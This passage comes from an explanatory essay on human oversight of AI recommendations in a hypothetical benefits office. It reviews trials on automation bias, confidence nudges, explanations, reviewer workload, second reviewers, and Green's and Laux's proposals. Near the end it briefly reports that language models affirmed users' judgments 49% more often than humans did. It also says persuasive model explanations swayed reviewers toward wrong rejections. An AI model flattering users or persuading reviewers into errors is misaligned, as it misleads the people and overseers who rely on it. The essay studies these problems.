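According to the trial's registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rate their confidence in the recommendation, and the software averages the ratings to set the traffic light. The light is red if the average is below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it is above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If the test accuracy were 90%, for example, ratings of 95%, 90% and 70% would average 85% and turn the light red.

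Reviewers scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps without knowing which group each physician was in. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small or quite large. If all of it came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points on those. In the same team's 2025 trial, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by 14 points on average, so the nudge may recover around half of the loss, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

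The physicians saw both cues together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The traffic light probably did more, because the general accuracy figure was the same for every case and couldn't show which recommendations were flawed. In signal detection terms, a general warning mainly makes people more willing to override any recommendation, while a cue about the particular case can help them tell correct recommendations from flawed ones. The overall score doesn't show whether the nudge also led physicians to reject correct recommendations.

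A bigger doubt is whether the light would work on errors that nobody planted. Three strong models may easily spot a mistake that a researcher inserted but be much worse at spotting ChatGPT's own mistakes, since different models can share a misconception and one of the three raters was GPT-5.1 itself. The benefits office should test such a light on its model's real errors before relying on it.

Showing people an AI's confidence without this outside check has had mixed results. An AI's probabilities for chest X-rays didn't help radiologists on average, but conformal prediction sets made people more accurate.

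How managers describe a system may also matter. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers by a research institute of the consultancy BCG. Managers found 18% fewer errors when the researchers presented the AI as an employee. They also felt less individually accountable for errors, by 9 percentage points, and attributed more accountability to the AI, by 8 points. This is a consultancy's own study, but describing a system as a model rather than an employee takes little effort.

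### Explanations that people skip or trust too easily

An explanation should help a reviewer find the fault in a wrong suggestion, but it can help only if the reviewer reads it. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender. Real $10,000 loans were at stake, and an AI predicted who would default.

According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, participants chose between two unemployed borrowers, one rated low-risk by the AI and the other high-risk. About 80% chose to see the ratings. When also offered an explanation of how the AI had reached them, only about 45% chose to see it.

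Pay affected this choice. According to *Preference for explainable AI*, Altiorem's summary of the study, some participants received a fixed $0.50 bonus and others received $1.00 if the loan was repaid. Those with the repayment bonus were more likely to look at the prediction but 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation.

The gap almost vanished when arbitrary details replaced the borrowers' demographic information, so the participants weren't just avoiding extra reading. Chan attributes the avoidance to wilful ignorance. An explanation might reveal that the AI had penalised women or non-white borrowers, which would make it harder to follow the profitable recommendation with a clear conscience. Participants who did see such an explanation were more likely to override the AI, but those with a financial reason to ignore discrimination were the least likely to read the explanations.

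Chan's second experiment removed the conflict over fairness and found another problem. Participants assessed a loan that an AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to find out whether that gap explained the label. They then learned that the borrower had spent the two years studying full-time for a professional certificate.

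This news made the explanation more useful, because if the gap had caused the label, the label rested on a misunderstanding and they could disregard it. Yet the amount they were willing to pay for it fell by 25.6%. The amount rose, by 23.7%, only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning. Similarly, a caseworker who learns something important from a phone call might feel less need to know why the model suggested refusal, even though that is when knowing would help most.

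The office could display explanations automatically, but reading them can do harm. Okoone's company blog post *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes an experiment in which people evaluated proposals with advice from a language model. When the model recommended rejection, a persuasive explanation made people more likely to agree, and they rejected more proposals that an expert panel thought worth advancing. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports research suggesting that explanations can raise trust without raising accuracy. Both accounts are second-hand, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

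There is little direct evidence from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent, assured language worsens automation bias, but none of the studies it reviewed tested this directly. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* notes that research on doctors and language models has mostly neglected how the models' explanations influence decisions.

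The most useful explanation is probably one that a caseworker can check. Given "Monthly income €1,900, from the March payslip; limit €1,700", the caseworker can look at the payslip and may find that the model is wrong. A well-written paragraph on why the claimant doesn't qualify is more persuasive but harder to check.

### Training

Training alone didn't prevent over-reliance in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The physicians in the nudge trial had also been trained, and the nudge still helped them, so other remedies can evidently help even after a course on AI.

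The content of training may matter more than its length. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people who saw a system's errors during training were better at identifying them later. Practice on one kind of error may not help people identify other kinds, so the office should train caseworkers on a wide range of the model's real mistakes.

Training cannot make up for documents missing from the file, such as payslips, but it may work better as part of a changed workflow. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors gain more from a language model when they also get AI training or use the model within a collaborative procedure.

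### A lower workload

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, told the Financial Times that overseers "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Faas, Kerstan and colleagues created similar conditions in four workshops (*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, 2025). They gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check 82 exam answers that an AI had marked, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

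Many workshop participants tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was weak and look there, or to concentrate on borderline marks. Some concentrated on the tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade, which is a poor way to find errors. The workshops explored what reviewers want, so they don't show which approach catches the most errors.

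Sending each caseworker fewer claims has two likely benefits. In the earlier example, the office picked out 200 of its 1,000 claims for review, and the suggestions for 60 of them were wrong. Caseworkers could spend five times as long on each file, and errors would make up 30% of what they saw instead of 10%. People tend to catch a larger share of errors when errors are common. However, nobody would see the 40 wrong suggestions among the other 800 claims.

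The case for longer reviews rests more on common sense than on trials. Having too little to do can also be a problem for reviewers. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles in which almost nothing happens.

### A second reviewer

If two caseworkers each miss half of the wrong suggestions, and their misses are independent, only a quarter of the wrong suggestions get past both. But suppose half of the errors are obvious to any careful reader and the other half can't be detected because the payslips are missing. Both caseworkers then miss the same half, so the second review catches no additional errors.

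Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, doubts that two people are enough even when they work independently. Neither can outvote the other, so a pair is almost always too small to benefit from pooling judgments. He would add a third person to the AI Act's two-person check if its purpose is to improve decisions. With only two people, he thinks the check makes more sense as a guard against bad motives, just as a jury of twelve is harder to corrupt than one person.

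Two caseworkers can be enough if one kind of error is much worse than the other. Suppose the office sends out a refusal only when two caseworkers separately confirm it. If each would confirm half of the wrongful refusals, a quarter of them go out. If each also rejects 5% of the correct refusals, nearly 10% of the correct refusals become mistaken grants. An office that cares most about wrongful refusals might accept that. Laux adds that groups can amplify their members' errors, so the caseworkers should record their answers before they talk.

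### What an interface cannot supply

The four conditions show why no single remedy is enough:

| Remedy | Condition it mainly supports | When it fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging first | Epistemic access | The caseworker gives up a correct answer after seeing the suggestion |
| Case-specific warning | Epistemic access | The models behind the warning share the error |
| Explanation | Epistemic access | The caseworker's bonus is a reason not to read it |
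| Training on real errors | Potentially all four | The file lacks the evidence |
| Fewer claims per person | Self-control, epistemic access | Managers block overrides |
| Second reviewer | Epistemic access, fitting intentions | Both reviewers lack the same information |
| Override without extra paperwork | Causal power | The caseworker doesn't notice the error |

Sterz and colleagues list five features of a system's design that can help human oversight, including intervention options and understandable outputs. They connect all five to causal power or epistemic access, not to self-control or fitting intentions, which depend on things like tiredness, motivation and job design.

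Faas and colleagues are more optimistic about using the interface to motivate reviewers. They think reviewers will stay engaged if it lets them contribute something meaningful and talk to other reviewers. That is plausible, but an interface can't change reviewers' bonuses or deadlines.

Intentions can also conflict within one job. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who has to both prevent unfair hiring and invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, the manager can't fully do both. A caseworker who must catch errors and close 40 claims a day has a similar conflict.

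Holding reviewers accountable for their decisions may make them more careful, but it can backfire if they have to justify only their overrides. The office could ask them to justify a random sample of all their decisions, including acceptances.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

All of these remedies are based on the assumption that human review is worth repairing. Green (2021) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which draws on 41 policy documents from around the world. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what such policies require. They rely too much on some outputs and too little on others, and they judge poorly which predictions are accurate.

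He also argues that the policies create a false sense of security and make flawed systems look acceptable, by leading people to expect that a reviewer will catch the errors. When a system then harms someone, its vendor and the agency that bought it can blame the reviewer. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

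Green would move the burden of proof to institutions. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only with approval.

The benefits office would therefore have to run its planted-error test before using the model on real claims. It would publish the error rates of caseworkers alone, the model alone and the two together. If caseworkers accepted 80 of 100 wrong suggestions, the office would have to improve the review, find another safeguard or do without the model. Current law doesn't expressly require such a test.

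Green's claim about ability fairly describes what usually happens when an organisation adds a reviewer and changes little else. It is too strong if it means that reviewers can't do the job under any conditions, because Allegheny's hotline workers treated wrong scores differently from right ones, and the nudge improved physicians' reasoning. The weaker claim is enough to support his proposal, which only requires an agency to show that its own arrangement works.

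There is less evidence on legitimacy and blame. Laux cites a study in which people initially trusted an AI system more when they heard that a human was in the loop, which fits the worry about false security. Green also gets some support from the incentive to add a token reviewer to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR. The AI Act seems to leave less room for token reviewers.

*Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment in which people oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. The reasoning of Sterz and colleagues implies that they were right to feel less responsible. Reviewers whose organisation gives them no real choice may therefore be unable to prevent harm and not feel responsible for it.

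### Designing for distrust

Laux accepts much of Green's proposal but sees a problem with the evidence it requires. An agency can count injuries fairly easily, but to show that reviewers protect fundamental rights, it has to decide what a fair outcome is. A written justification can make that choice look more certain than it is.

His own approach borrows from democratic theory. Voters can trust a government partly because elections, courts and separate powers are designed on the assumption that officials may fail or misbehave. He applies the same distrust to the people who oversee AI, through six principles. Agencies should justify their oversight, with tests where possible. Auditors should rotate so they don't depend on pleasing one client. Groups should sometimes decide instead of individuals, and no oversight body should have unlimited powers. People affected by a decision should be able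 to appeal or go to court. Agencies should also publish how the oversight works and how well reviewers did in tests.

These principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on every two years is harder to capture but knows less about the system. Laux doesn't offer a formula for such trade-offs. His principles are arguments about good institutions, and he hasn't tested them on reviewers. The requirement to publish test results seems the most valuable, because several of the others depend on it. For example, a claimant can hardly challenge poor oversight in court without knowing that it is poor.

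Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, thinks it is a mistake to focus on one person and one machine. In her view, reviewers' expertise comes from their relationships with colleagues, with the system's developers and with the people their decisions affect. A confident risk score may discourage a caseworker from asking a colleague about an odd case. Chatbots could make this worse. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgments 49% more often than humans did, and users preferred the models that did so.

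Her essay doesn't test whether stronger relationships lead reviewers to catch more errors, but it's easy to see how they could. A caseworker who notices three strange refusals in a week can learn from a colleague that they aren't a coincidence, and a developer can then look for the cause. A claimant can explain what the file leaves out. Talking to colleagues could make second reviews less independent, but caseworkers can record their answers separately and discuss them afterwards.

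### The case for keeping a person

The strongest reply to Green is that review has purposes besides catching errors. If the state refuses someone money for rent, it owes them an answer from a person who can give reasons and change the decision. That person treats the claimant as someone to reason with, which software can't do in the same sense, however accurate it is. A court or a newspaper can also question an official who has to sign a refusal.

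Appeals are another reason to keep caseworkers who perform badly in tests. A caseworker who catches only 20 of 100 errors from the files alone may catch most of them when claimants bring in the missing payslips. If the office removes its caseworkers, it also removes the people who could have heard their appeals, and claimants may have to disprove their supposed debts themselves, as they did under Robodebt.

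This reply applies to a cruder position than Green's, since he doesn't propose simply removing human oversight. It also defends only some kinds of review. A caseworker who clicks "accept" without opening the file gives the claimant no hearing and can't explain the refusal. The caseworker's approval then makes accountability worse by directing attention away from the people who chose the system and set the deadlines. Appeals can't substitute for accurate decisions, because many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

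An office can keep the benefits claimed in the reply without having a person check every suggestion. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 suggestions are refusals. Reviewing all 1,000 at ten minutes each takes about 167 hours. If the law allowed automatic grants, caseworkers could use those hours for the refusals alone. That would give them about 33 minutes for each, enough to phone the claimant. A small team could check a random sample of the grants, since some would also be wrong.

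Replacing case-by-case review makes sense when caseworkers still fail the test after the office has fixed problems with their files, time and authority. It also makes sense when the error can't be seen in a single case, as with a model that refuses one group slightly too often. Depending on the failure, the replacement could be a set rule that catches conflicting income records or an analyst who compares refusal rates across groups. If caseworkers do better without the model than with it, the office should switch the model off.

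### What evidence could settle

An office can plant wrong suggestions to test whether its reviewers catch them, and whether a nudge or a longer review helps. This method can't test whether oversight rules encourage agencies to adopt bad systems. To test that, researchers could describe the same flawed system to a group of officials, tell only half of them that it includes a human reviewer, and ask them all whether they would buy it.

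The claim about blame can also be tested. Researchers could compare who lost their job or paid compensation after known failures with who had the power to prevent those failures. For appeals, an agency could introduce a phone call before refusal in randomly chosen offices and count how many wrongful refusals it corrects.

No experiment can determine how many extra errors we should accept in order to give people a hearing, or whether an accurate refusal wrongs someone whose case no person considered. In Green's second stage, the public can at least consider those questions before the system is in use.
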